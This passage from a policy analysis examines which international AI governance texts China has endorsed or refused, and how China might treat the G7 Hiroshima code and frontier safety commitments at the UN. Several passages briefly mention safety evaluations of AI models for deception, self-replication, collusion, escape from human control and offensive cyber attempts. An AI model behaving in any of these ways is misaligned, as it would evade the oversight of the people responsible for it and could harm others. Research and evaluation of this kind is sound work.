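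The positions were reversed in Paris in February 2025, when China signed the AI Action Summit's final statement with some 60 others and the United States and Britain did not, as RTHK (2025), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, reported. AI Action Summit (2025) lists China among the signatories.

The signatories, including China, acknowledged existing efforts on AI, among them the work of the OECD, the Council of Europe and "the G7 including the Hiroshima AI Process", which produced the G7 code. They also commended the Seoul summit, whose texts China had not signed, and noted the voluntary commitments made there.

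China conceded little by doing so. "Acknowledging" is a weak verb, and the G7 was one name among many in a list that opened with the General Assembly's resolutions and included the African Union's AI strategy. The signatories also backed the UN's planned Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue, and looked forward to the 2025 World AI Conference, China's annual event in Shanghai. A sponsor who wanted Beijing to tolerate a reference to the G7 code could copy this arrangement.

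China and the United States both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a year later (AI Impact Summit, 2026, nos. 15 and 86). The official list has 89 names, including the EU and a UN agricultural fund, but IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) put the total at 91 a few days after the summit.

The New Delhi Declaration contained little for China to refuse. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in a short text, the participants promised to respect national sovereignty, and they mostly "took note of" projects for sharing tools and training. The text no longer mentioned catastrophic harm or risk thresholds. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as "thinner on binding commitments" than on investment. China's endorsement is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a demanding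 safety text.

### The paired resolutions of 2024

The two General Assembly resolutions of 2024 are better evidence, because the United States and China had to negotiate over wording. The United States began first. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reports that the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, had been seeking China's support since December 2023, and that American diplomats accepted comments and changes from 120 countries. The Assembly adopted the American text without a vote on 21 March, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. China was one of its 123 co-sponsors, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

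China filed its own draft in June. The first co-sponsors, listed in the UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024), were developing countries such as Algeria, Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan, and included no G7 member. The United States had joined them by the time the Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 July (Bloomberg, 2024). Foreign Minister Wang Yi later put the final number of co-sponsors at 143.

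Several choices of wording made this mutual support possible. Both resolutions cover only non-military AI, which leaves out the subject on which the two governments trust each other least. The American text bases its values on the UN Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. China's resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), opens with the same two documents, so China could hardly call them the values of a small circle. The American text also accepts that countries take different approaches to regulation.

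The hardest subject was access to technology. China's resolution calls for "an open, fair and nondiscriminatory business environment". Zhang (2024) quoted the phrase near the top of *UNGA adopts proposal by China on AI*, a report for China Daily. To a Chinese reader, it sounds like a complaint about American chip controls. The American resolution already contained almost the same phrase, which an American could read as a complaint about how China treats foreign companies. Neither text names export controls, so each side could sign the other's without conceding anything.

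Fu Cong called the two resolutions complementary, with the American one "more general" and China's focused on capacity-building, according to Geopolitechs' *Chinese Foreign Minister at UN*. Bloomberg called China's resolution largely symbolic. Both descriptions seem fair. The resolutions show that Beijing will co-sponsor a text its main rival drafted, if every UN member can change the draft and the final wording avoids the worst disputes.

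The United States and China did not cooperate on carrying out the resolutions. Each helped set up a separate Group of Friends, an informal set of countries that meets at the UN to promote a subject. The United States and Morocco formed one on AI for sustainable development, the theme of the American resolution. China proposed another on capacity-building, the theme of its own resolution, and launched it with Zambia in December 2024.

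A country can join both, but China's offer was more concrete. Within two months of the July resolution, China and the UN Secretariat had held a workshop in Shanghai for officials from nearly 40 countries. In September Wang promised ten more workshops by the end of 2025. China used a consensus resolution as the basis for a programme it largely ran itself, and a club that brings its text to the UN should expect China to do something similar afterwards.

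### Military AI

On military AI, China has moved the other way, from agreement to refusal. It agreed to the first REAIM text at The Hague in February 2023. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counts 57 states in support, including every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia. According to the Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*, more than 60 states supported the text, and China recommended working through the UN.

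REAIM (2023) is a modest call that recognises that states use military AI in different ways and asks for a "balanced" discussion that would also benefit developing countries. The United States presented a stricter declaration, with ten measures, at the same summit. By November, 45 countries had joined the US declaration, and the South China Morning Post noted that China was not among them.

At the second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, 61 states supported a Blueprint for Action, according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). China sent a delegation but did not endorse the Blueprint. When a Chinese broadcaster asked about the summit the next day, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning listed China's principles and said other participants had recognised them. Her answer, published in China's Ministry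 of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024), does not mention the Blueprint. Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024) complained that foreign media had "hyped" the refusal but gave no reason for it.

A passage on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, highlighted in AFP's report *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (Fortune, 2024), may not explain why China refused to sign. Nuclear powers dislike outside conditions on their arsenals, but two months later Xi affirmed much the same principle with the American president in Lima. China also did not endorse the third summit's text, which left the nuclear point out.

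The third text, the Pathways to Action, came out of the February 2026 summit in A Coruña. The Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 endorsers, including Pakistan, one of China's closest partners, but not China or the United States. REAIM (2026) begins by accepting that military AI can protect civilians and help commanders comply with the law, so the text is hardly hostile to armed forces. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, notes that it was the first REAIM text that neither China nor the United States backed.

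Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises the fullest Chinese explanation of the refusal, an article by Beijing Daily reporter Jin Liang. Jin wrote that the principles were vague, that they might lock in Western dominance and contain ideological bias, and, with unusual frankness, that China needed room to develop its own military AI. But Jin does not speak for the government, and the foreign ministry's own account of the summit did not explain the refusal. In it, the ministry urged countries to stop pursuing absolute military advantage, keep weapons under human control, obey humanitarian law and manage military AI in tiers. It also asked for a UN role and for standards "based on broad consensus".

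The Netherlands and South Korea, the founders of REAIM, sponsored General Assembly resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025, which RSIS describes as a way to take the summits' ideas to more states. Only Russia and North Korea voted against the first resolution. China had declined REAIM's Blueprint three months earlier but did not oppose this UN text from the same sponsors.

China does not support every AI text put to the General Assembly, however, even though it prefers that forum. In 2025 the Assembly also passed a resolution, open to all members, on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state, including China, voted against it or abstained. Their shared position suggests that China withheld its support because of what the text covered.

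### What happened with cybercrime

The longest test of China's approach has been over cybercrime. In 2001 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that now has 46 member states, opened the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime for signature. European governments had written it with the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa. It sets out which acts countries should treat as crimes, what powers police need to collect electronic evidence, and how countries should help each other's investigations.

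About 80 states have joined the convention, but China has not. It did not help write the text, and a country outside the Council of Europe can join only by invitation, which needs the consent of every existing party. China also objected to an article that lets police obtain data stored in another country without asking that country's government, if the person entitled to release the data agrees. It regarded this kind of access as a breach of sovereignty.

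In 2019 Russia proposed that the UN negotiate a new cybercrime treaty, and China co-sponsored the resolution. The General Assembly approved it by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions. Western governments had opposed the idea but joined the talks after losing the vote. Negotiators agreed on a text in August 2024, the Assembly adopted it without a vote that December, and China signed it in Hanoi in October 2025.

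The UN treaty covers most of the same offences as the Budapest Convention, such as breaking into computers and interfering with data, and gives police many of the same powers. But it has an article protecting sovereignty and no equivalent of the disputed rule on access. It also makes states cooperate over electronic evidence for any crime that carries at least four years in prison, which goes well beyond hacking. Western negotiators secured human rights safeguards, though many rights groups and technology companies thought them too weak.

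The case suggests that, on AI too, China will care a great deal whether it is being asked to endorse a text or can help rewrite it. It did not join the original in more than twenty years, yet it signed a treaty with much the same core after a negotiation open to everyone. The new treaty dropped a rule that the countries that wrote the original valued, and added powers that many of them disliked.

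The parallel with cybercrime is imperfect. A criminal law treaty binds the states that join it, so China had more reason to read every article closely than it would with a voluntary code. Russia led the campaign for a UN treaty, and China supported it. Western governments defended the Budapest Convention as it stood and never offered it to the General Assembly for rewriting. Their opponents started a rival treaty. If the G7 treated its code the same way, it might face a competing UN text that it had not chosen to start.

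### Where the five questions work and where they fail

Whether China had a say in writing a text predicts its support fairly well. China did not support any text it had no chance to negotiate, and it accepted the OECD's principles only once they reached a body where it had a say. But Chinese officials also attended the ministers' meeting in Seoul and the last two REAIM summits without endorsing the texts that came out of them.

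Whether a text mentions political values predicts China's position less well than its speeches suggest. China accepted "democratic values" at the G20 in 2019 but later declined a ministerial statement that did not contain the phrase. Either its objection has hardened since 2019 or it matters less than Beijing says. At the AI summits, the amount of discretion a text leaves to national governments is a better predictor. China signed the general texts but not the one that covered external evaluations and thresholds.

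Offers of help for developing countries hardly distinguish the texts China accepted from those it refused, because nearly every recent text includes some. Whether a text restricts access to technology probably matters most, but none of the twelve would have kept chips or models from anyone, so the record cannot show how China would vote on one that did.

Subject matter explains China's choices better than opposition to Washington or alignment with developing countries. Since 2023 China has endorsed no text on military AI outside the UN, whereas the Seoul summit is the only gathering on civilian AI in the table where it withheld support. The United States also backed six of the seven texts China supported, and several developing countries signed the Seoul statement, which China did not sign.

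Twelve cases are few, and they are not independent. The two Seoul texts came out of one summit, and the refusals at the last two REAIM meetings may reflect a single decision. China gave no official reason for any of its five absences. Its signatures also required little of it. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that texts from very different bodies share a framing in which AI opens a new era, cannot be stopped, and brings both opportunities and risks, and a government can agree to that without changing anything it does.

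The record suggests that China would be more receptive to an open rewrite than to an endorsement, and to a general text than to a specific one. It doesn't justify a percentage forecast, because nobody appears to have asked the General Assembly to endorse a G7 code or a set of company promises on AI by name. The closest precedent is the G20's 2019 decision, but the G20 has only twenty members, and China and the United States had far less to fight over in AI that year.

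## The G7 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI

Japan, which had taken the OECD's AI principles to the G20 in 2019, chaired the G7 in 2023. At the Hiroshima summit that May, the leaders agreed on the need to govern generative AI "in accordance with G-7 values", as Caixin's *G-7 Leaders Agree to Set Up 'Hiroshima Process' to Govern AI* (2023) reported. They gave their ministers until the end of the year to produce results.

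In *Systemic Strategy*, Jiang Tianjiao and Zhang Shuyan (2026), of Fudan University in Shanghai, trace Japan's work towards the code back to 2016, when Japan put draft principles for AI research to the G7's technology ministers and won the support of Germany, Italy and Britain. In their account, Japan could not match American or Chinese technology, so it sought influence partly by bringing drafted texts to meetings.

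G7 leaders welcomed the finished code on 30 October 2023. In the same statement, they asked developers to commit to applying it and told ministers to consult governments, companies, academics and civil society outside the G7, including in developing countries. The G7 had therefore already settled the text when its leaders told ministers to consult developing countries.

### How the code spread beyond the G7

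In the code, the G7 promised to develop ways of monitoring whether developers follow it. It turned to the OECD for this, which Japan has described as effectively the G7's permanent secretariat. Experts from G7 countries helped draft a reporting form, and 20 organisations from 10 countries tested it between July and September 2024, according to the OECD. The reporting scheme opened in February 2025, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

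An organisation that takes part fills in a form describing how it finds and manages risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. The OECD does not check them, and taking part does not certify that an organisation complies with the code. In May, the OECD (2026) launched a second version of the form, which is simpler for small firms and has separate questions for those who build models, those who build applications and those who use them.

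By late November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports from about 44 organisations, many of which had reported twice. The organisations came from eleven countries, and none was Chinese. They ranged from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon to the Paris transport operator and a Korean preparatory school. More than 50 organisations pledged in May to use the new form, and none of them appears to be Chinese either.

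The scheme is open to any organisation that develops, provides or uses advanced AI, so a Chinese company could apparently report. None has, perhaps because Chinese developers dislike a scheme with the G7's name on it or see no commercial benefit. Their absence is weak evidence of a boycott, because no organisation from Africa or Latin America has reported either.

Governments can show support separately by joining the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which Japan launched in May 2024 for countries that back the "spirit" of the process. *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists 57 countries and the European Union as members. China is not on the list, but India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Vietnam are, along with Cambodia and Laos, which have close ties to Beijing. Egypt is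 also a member, and it later became one of the 29 founders of WAICO, as Kazakhstan Today's *Kazakhstan Becomes Founding Member of Global AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported, so its government evidently saw no need to choose between the two groups.

By March 2026 the group had 66 countries and regions and 38 partner organisations (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). Its action plan includes some of the practical help that China says developing countries need. The World Bank and Japan are to run courses on AI skills and infrastructure, and Japan's aid agency is to expand its online training. The process already has a link to the UN system through the UN Development Programme, a partner that plans to help more than 20 countries prepare for AI.

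If the EU is still the only "region", the Friends Group has 65 states, about a third of the UN's membership. In the committee vote on Russia's draft in November 2026, 69 votes would have been enough to win, so the group could come close to passing a resolution by itself if it voted together. But supporting the spirit of the process does not oblige a government to adopt the code, let alone vote for it.

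The G7 shows little sign of wanting a UN vote on its code. *AI Diplomacy*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the Hiroshima process and the UN as separate strands of Japan's work. The EU's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement delivered at the UN meeting in Geneva, argues for an approach grounded in human rights law and does not mention the code. The United States, which rejects central control of AI by international bodies, might not welcome a UN resolution on the code either.

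### The code beside China's own rules

Much of the code would be familiar to a Chinese company. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures on generative AI in July 2023. The measures bind companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. Binding rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. The same month, a national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which is guidance with no penalties of its own.

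**Risk assessment.** The G7 wants developers to test models at several stages, especially before release, and to use independent outside testers as well as their own staff. It lists dangers including help with making chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Framework 2.0 covers much of this. It warns that AI could spread knowledge of such weapons and that people could lose control of advanced systems. It grades risks by how people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread.

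The tests China requires, however, mostly concern content. A company must complete a security assessment before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. The national standard for these services lists 31 risks, and the first group is content that violates "core socialist values". The Framework covers weapons and loss of control most fully, but it is voluntary. A Chinese company can also assess itself and send the results to the regulator, so China has no close equivalent to the G7's independent testers.

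**Incident reporting.** Chinese rules require faster reporting than the code but much less openness. Since November 2025, companies have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within four hours, or within one hour if they run critical infrastructure. The G7 code sets no deadline, but it asks developers to share information with one another, governments, researchers and, where relevant, the public. This includes information about unintended dangerous abilities and attempts to get around safeguards. A model deceiving its testers would fit naturally in such a report, but it would not necessarily count as a cybersecurity incident in China.

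The G7 also wants developers to publish a report on every significant new release, covering the model's limits and the results of safety tests. Chinese companies give regulators a good deal of information before launch, but the Interim Measures do not require them to publish their assessments. This is probably the biggest difference between the two systems.

**Security.** The code says developers should protect a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, from theft and from disloyal employees. China's Cybersecurity Law already requires companies to protect their networks and data, though in more general terms. But many Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and Beijing promotes open-source AI as a benefit to other countries. The code warns against "unsanctioned release", which would not cover a company's own decision to publish. Chinese negotiators would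 still want to ensure that nobody could use the passage as an argument against open models.

China requires more content labelling than the G7 code recommends. The code recommends watermarks or similar techniques "where technically feasible". Chinese providers must put visible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content and add hidden labels, which include the provider's name or code, to the file's metadata. Online platforms must look for the hidden labels and warn users.

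The G7 code and China's rules differ on tracing users. Under the G7 code, the hidden data need not identify the user. A Chinese provider may leave off the visible label if a user asks, but it must then record who received the content and keep that record for at least six months.

China and the G7 both want international technical standards but may disagree about which ones. Under the Friends Group's plan, Adobe proposed a seminar with Sony, Nikon, Canon and Microsoft on Content Credentials, a system for recording where a file came from. China has its own compulsory standard for labels. A UN paragraph encouraging "international standards" would suit everyone because it would leave the choice of standards to the standards bodies.

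The G7 code and China's Interim Measures have similar provisions on data protection. The G7 asks developers to manage the quality of their training data, reduce bias, and respect privacy and copyright. The Interim Measures require lawful data sources, respect for intellectual property and, where the law calls for it, people's consent to the use of their personal information. But Chinese developers are also supposed to screen their training data for illegal content, a category that includes political speech, whereas the G7's provision on data quality has no such political meaning.

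A UN text built from these actions would therefore contain little that is new to Chinese developers, apart from independent testing and public reports. It would also be less of a burden than the laws they are already subject to, because it would be voluntary.

### The wording Beijing would resist

The code mentions democracy or democratic values in four places. It says organisations should respect democracy and prioritise research on "upholding democratic values", and both of these are general enough for a government not to contest. The other two passages could be used against a particular product. One says it is "not acceptable" to develop or deploy systems that undermine democratic values, and the other lists threats to those values among the risks developers should test for. A foreign tester could cite either passage against a Chinese chatbot that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square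 crackdown.

Chinese writers disagree on how much the phrase matters. Jiang and Zhang write of "so-called" democratic values, but they interpret the G7's version as fairness, accountability, transparency, safety and preventing online abuse, none of which Beijing opposes. They also note that Japan kept its own understanding of democratic AI, which stresses equal access for people without technical knowledge.

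The Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences' *Research Report on Global AI Governance*, written with 14 other Chinese institutions in 2024, observes that developed countries link AI with "freedom, democracy, human rights, and other issues" in a passage on why governance is fragmented. But it later lists democracy and freedom among the universal values that AI should serve. China evidently accepts these terms when it helps to decide what they mean.

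The code's human rights language is easier to negotiate. In the only sentence addressed to states, the G7 calls on them to meet their obligations under international human rights law, and China co-sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI that is based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The G7 also wants companies to follow two sets of guidelines on responsible business. The UN's Human Rights Council endorsed one of them without a vote in 2011. The other comes from the OECD, to which China does not belong, and negotiators could drop the reference to it without losing much.

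The G7's authorship is harder to fix by amendment, because the group keeps control of the code. The G7 calls the code a "living document" and has promised to update it as necessary. If the General Assembly endorsed the code without specifying the October 2023 version, the G7 could later change a text that carried the UN's approval. China would have no say in those changes or in how the OECD monitors the code's use. Many governments outside the G7 could share this practical objection.

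### What Chinese officials and scholars have said

No Chinese official appears to have commented publicly on the code by name. China's foreign ministry denounced the Hiroshima summit on the day the leaders' communiqué came out, but in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on G7 Hiroshima Summit's Hyping up of China-related Issues* (2023) it was answering a question about Taiwan, Hong Kong, Xinjiang, "economic coercion" and other disputes. A day earlier, CISS, a Tsinghua University centre, had accused the G7 of Cold War thinking and a taste for "small circles" in *关于对2023年七国集团系列会议的评论* (2023), a commentary about Ukraine and regional security.

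Scholars have come closer to discussing the code. In October 2023, the month the G7 issued it, Lu Chuanying and colleagues (2023) published *建构人工智能发展的国际规则* (Building International Rules for AI Development) for a think tank under the Shanghai city government. They wrote that some countries wanted to spread the consensus of their small circles as international rules. Their examples included NATO, the AUKUS defence pact and Britain's upcoming AI summit, but not the Hiroshima process. They also advised China to keep talking to the United States, Europe and Japan.

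The Shanghai Academy's survey of international efforts also omits the Hiroshima process, although it covers the OECD and the promises companies made in Seoul. Jiang and Zhang give it the fullest treatment of the three, and their tone is close to admiring. They describe the Friends Group as a tool of Japanese diplomacy towards developing countries and suggest that other countries with limited AI industries could learn from Japan's methods.

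None of these scholars speaks for the government, and its silence on the code is hard to interpret. Beijing may think the code too unimportant to attack, or may prefer not to commit itself yet. Either way, Chinese diplomats could accept part of the code without having to retract a public condemnation.

In June 2026 the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian accused the G7 by name of using "small circle" rules, but he was talking about trade. The G7 had just promised to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths and other critical minerals, CGTN (2026) reported, and he was defending China's export controls. His remark shows that Beijing applies the phrase to the G7, but not what Beijing thinks of the group's work on AI.

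### Two draft paragraphs for the General Assembly

Suppose that Japan wanted the General Assembly to support the code. Its diplomats could ask for a direct endorsement:

> *Endorses* the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems, and *calls upon* Member States to encourage organizations within their jurisdiction to follow it.

Or they could leave out the G7 and restate the main actions:

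> *Encourages* Member States, in line with their national laws and circumstances, to promote the following practices among developers of the most advanced civilian AI: testing for serious risks before and after release, including by independent experts; sharing information about incidents; protecting models against theft; marking AI-generated content; using international technical standards; and safeguarding personal data and intellectual property; and *invites* support for developing countries that wish to apply them.

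Both are invented for illustration. The five questions give quite different results for them.

| Question | The endorsement | The restatement |
|---|---|---|
| Did China help write it, or can it reopen it? | China can bargain over the paragraph but not over the code | China can propose changes to every line |
| Does it require particular political values? | Yes, through the code | No |
| Does it restrict access to technology? | No | No, but China may want a safeguard for open models |
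| Does it leave implementation to national law? | Largely, since the code lets jurisdictions differ | Yes, in its opening words |
| Does it give developing countries a voice and practical help? | Very little | A voice in the negotiation, and help if somebody pays for it |

China would first try to change the paragraph's verb. If the sponsors refused, it would probably abstain on the endorsement or, if nobody called a vote, dissociate itself from the paragraph. It could also vote against, but that would do it some political harm, because the paragraph takes no technology away from anyone and many developing countries belong to the Friends Group. China showed similar caution over military AI in 2024, when it declined a summit text but did not oppose the related UN resolution.

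"Join after amendment" best describes how China would treat the restatement. China would probably ask for firmer promises of training and computing power, and for the phrase about a nondiscriminatory business environment from its own 2024 resolution. It would also have reason to remove "including by independent experts" or to add "as appropriate". If Japan drafted the paragraph with members of the Group of 77 from the start, China might even co-sponsor it.

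An easier option for Japan is to have the Assembly "take note of" the code. China accepted a similar mention in Paris in 2025 and could probably let this one pass without a vote, but this wording would not give Japan the Assembly's approval of the code.

### Would Beijing refuse both?

There are several reasons to expect a double refusal. China did not sign the ministers' statement at Seoul in 2024, perhaps because it was too specific, and the restatement is fairly specific too. Diplomats could easily match its list to the G7's actions, and Japanese officials would be tempted to present its adoption as a success for the Hiroshima process. China also has less need of a Japanese text now that it has WAICO, where it can help write rules of its own. After the quarrel over minerals, Beijing may also be unwilling to do the G7 a favour.

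The Seoul comparison is the most serious of these points, but the restatement is less demanding than the Seoul text. It sets no thresholds for severe risk and defers to national law. It would also go through a UN negotiation in which China could change it.

Beijing has also accepted AI texts before that it knew originated abroad. It accepted the OECD's principles at the G20, and in 2024 it co-sponsored an American-led resolution with "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI in its title, the same three adjectives the G7 uses for the aim of its code. Chinese officials describe WAICO as a complement to the UN, so they would find it awkward to cite WAICO as a reason for rejecting a UN text. The dispute over minerals could make the talks more hostile, but it gives China no argument against testing models or labelling deepfakes.

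The sceptics' case is much stronger on independent testing and public safety reports, because these are the parts of the code furthest from Chinese practice. The restatement already leaves out the public reports. If the sponsors restored them and refused to soften the wording on independent experts, China might well abstain on the second draft as well as the first. Japan would then have to decide whether those provisions mattered more to it than China's support.

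## Safety commitments made by AI companies

The Chinese developer Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where China's government signed neither of the main texts. By signing, Zhipu promised independent testing and public reporting, which Beijing might resist in a UN text.

### What the companies promised at Seoul

Each company promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, check how close its models came to them and decide in advance how to respond. If it could not keep the risk below a threshold, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" (quoted in MLex, 2025). The promise covers development as well as release, so a company could not keep it just by withholding a dangerous model from the public.

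The companies also promised to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025, so that outsiders could see the thresholds and judge whether they were serious. Each company would set its own thresholds with advice from others, including governments, Tech Monitor reported. The text that AGORA reproduces includes a company's home government among these advisers. For Zhipu, that is China's government, so Britain and South Korea announced the promises without claiming any say over how a Chinese company would carry them out.

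Nine of the sixteen original signatories of the commitments were American, and only Zhipu was Chinese. Britain added more companies three days before the Paris summit, including two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI. Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and Moonshot did not join.

### What the Chinese signatories have published

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled its Seoul commitments. In December 2025, the *AI Safety Index*, a comparison of developers by the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, still found major gaps in Z.ai's risk disclosures and safety framework. It is unclear whether any of the three signatories has published a full set of thresholds since.

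xAI and Meta, both American signatories of the Seoul commitments, lagged too. The Future of Life Institute put them in the same tier as Z.ai. Google kept its promise by publishing a framework, and it has kept revising it. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) added a lower set of warning levels to catch less extreme risks sooner. Outsiders can compare the versions and complain if Google relaxes the framework.

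The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only 31 had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the model, and nine of those had one by the day of launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure at all for 813 of the models.

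These figures probably make the companies look somewhat worse than they are. The count includes years when few developers anywhere published such tests, and it gives minor models the same weight as flagships. Companies may also have tested in private, and Chinese law requires many of them to send security assessments to the regulator. But the Seoul promise was to inform the public, and the figures show that the companies have done this very poorly.

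### China's own pledges

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, as well as Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, the three Chinese companies on the Seoul list. Moonshot was not among the first signatories.

The Alliance belongs to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT also helps set national AI standards and evaluates models. The Alliance held a second round of commitments in 2025, without DeepSeek. Concordia AI also records a separate pledge on AI agents signed by thirteen companies.

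Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, wrote a more technical framework in 2025 with two kinds of threshold. A "yellow line" is an early warning, and a "red line" marks an intolerable risk. The laboratory applied the framework to existing models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), testing for seven dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research by AI, deception, self-replication and collusion between systems.

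| | Seoul commitments | Industry Alliance commitments | Shanghai framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who promises | Sixteen companies at first, three of them Chinese after later additions | Seventeen Chinese companies at first | Nobody; it is a method that developers may use |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) | Internal and external tests for severe threats | Tests before each release or update, with priority for reliability in fields such as health, finance and law | Tests for seven severe dangers |
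| Thresholds | Each company sets its own and stops if it cannot stay below them | "Realistic safety risk baselines", with no promise to stop | Red lines, beyond which developers should suspend work or release |
| Transparency | A public framework, with room to withhold sensitive details | Public information on safety measures and on a model's abilities, limits and risks | Published test results |
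| Open-weight release | No separate rule | "Appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives" | Controlled release for models past a yellow line |
| Role of the state | Two host governments announce; home governments advise | The industry ministry's think tank organises | A state-backed laboratory is co-author |

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the similarity between the Seoul and Alliance commitments distinctive, and the two are close on testing and disclosure. They differ on what a company does after a bad test result. Seoul signatories should have a threshold and a plan to stop, while Alliance signatories have promised to define a baseline and manage the risk, so they could release almost any model without violating their commitments. The Alliance companies also put more weight on whether a model gives reliable answers in a hospital or a bank than on whether it could help someone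 build a weapon.

The Shanghai framework supplies the missing part, since its red line works much like a Seoul threshold. In its 2025 tests, the laboratory found that some models had crossed yellow lines but none had crossed a red one. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the tests in five of the areas. The consultancy Concordia AI runs a separate monitoring platform, and by August 2026 its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, was reporting that several models had crossed a key threshold there. This puts no duty on the models' developers, because they made no commitments to Concordia AI.

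China already has experts who write stopping rules and companies that sign pledges, but its best-known pledge has no stopping rule. Adding one would not require Beijing to borrow foreign ideas.

### How Chinese developers behaved in 2026

Moonshot's conduct in October 2026 is the best evidence that a Chinese company will give up some capability for safety. Its earlier model, Kimi K3, had no effective barrier to misuse. According to CAISI, the American testing body, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations when British and American government testers asked it to.

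Baptista (2026) reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that for the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training material and from the simulated tasks used in later training, while keeping general coding skills. For comparison, the company also trained a version without these cuts. On Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the uncut version solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 percent.

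The cuts to the model's hacking skills doubled the share of tasks it failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But Kimi K3, the model it replaced, had solved only 33.3 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), so the restrained model was still far better at hacking. I suspect much of this ability comes from general coding skill, which Moonshot did not want to remove.

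Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limit rises whenever another developer releases a stronger model, whereas a Seoul threshold should mark a level of harm that stays intolerable whatever competitors do. If every developer followed Moonshot's rule, open-weight models would never be the first to reach a new level of cyber capability, but they could still match any closed model that had reached it.

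Other companies took similar steps. Chang (2026) reported in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* that Tencent limited the cybersecurity data used to train its Hy4 model. Tencent also published an 81-page safety report on the model that included outside tests for severe risks, the first such report from a major Chinese AI company according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. DeepSeek paid a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control, and Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before releasing the weights in stages.

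These examples weaken the case that Beijing could never accept independent testing. Tencent and DeepSeek invited outside testers without any UN text asking them to, and the government does not seem to have objected. But the companies chose the testers and decided what to publish. Chinese negotiators might accept a sentence encouraging companies to use independent experts but refuse one that let foreigners pick the experts.

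Whether a company signed a commitment is a poor predictor of this behaviour. Moonshot made its cuts without having signed at Seoul or in the first Alliance round, while Zhipu signed both times and was slow to publish. Competition, foreign criticism and the prospect of Chinese legislation may explain more. In September 2026 the national standards committee, TC260, also replaced the previous year's guidance with *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which includes preventing loss of control among its principles and has an appendix on grading risks.

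### Open-weight models

A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it or block a customer. Once it publishes the weights, it can do neither, and users can remove the safeguards. A developer that promises not to deploy a model above a threshold can therefore apply that promise to an open model only before release, because it can't reverse the release if someone later discovers a new danger. A cautious developer would want a lower threshold for open weights than for the same model offered as a paid service.

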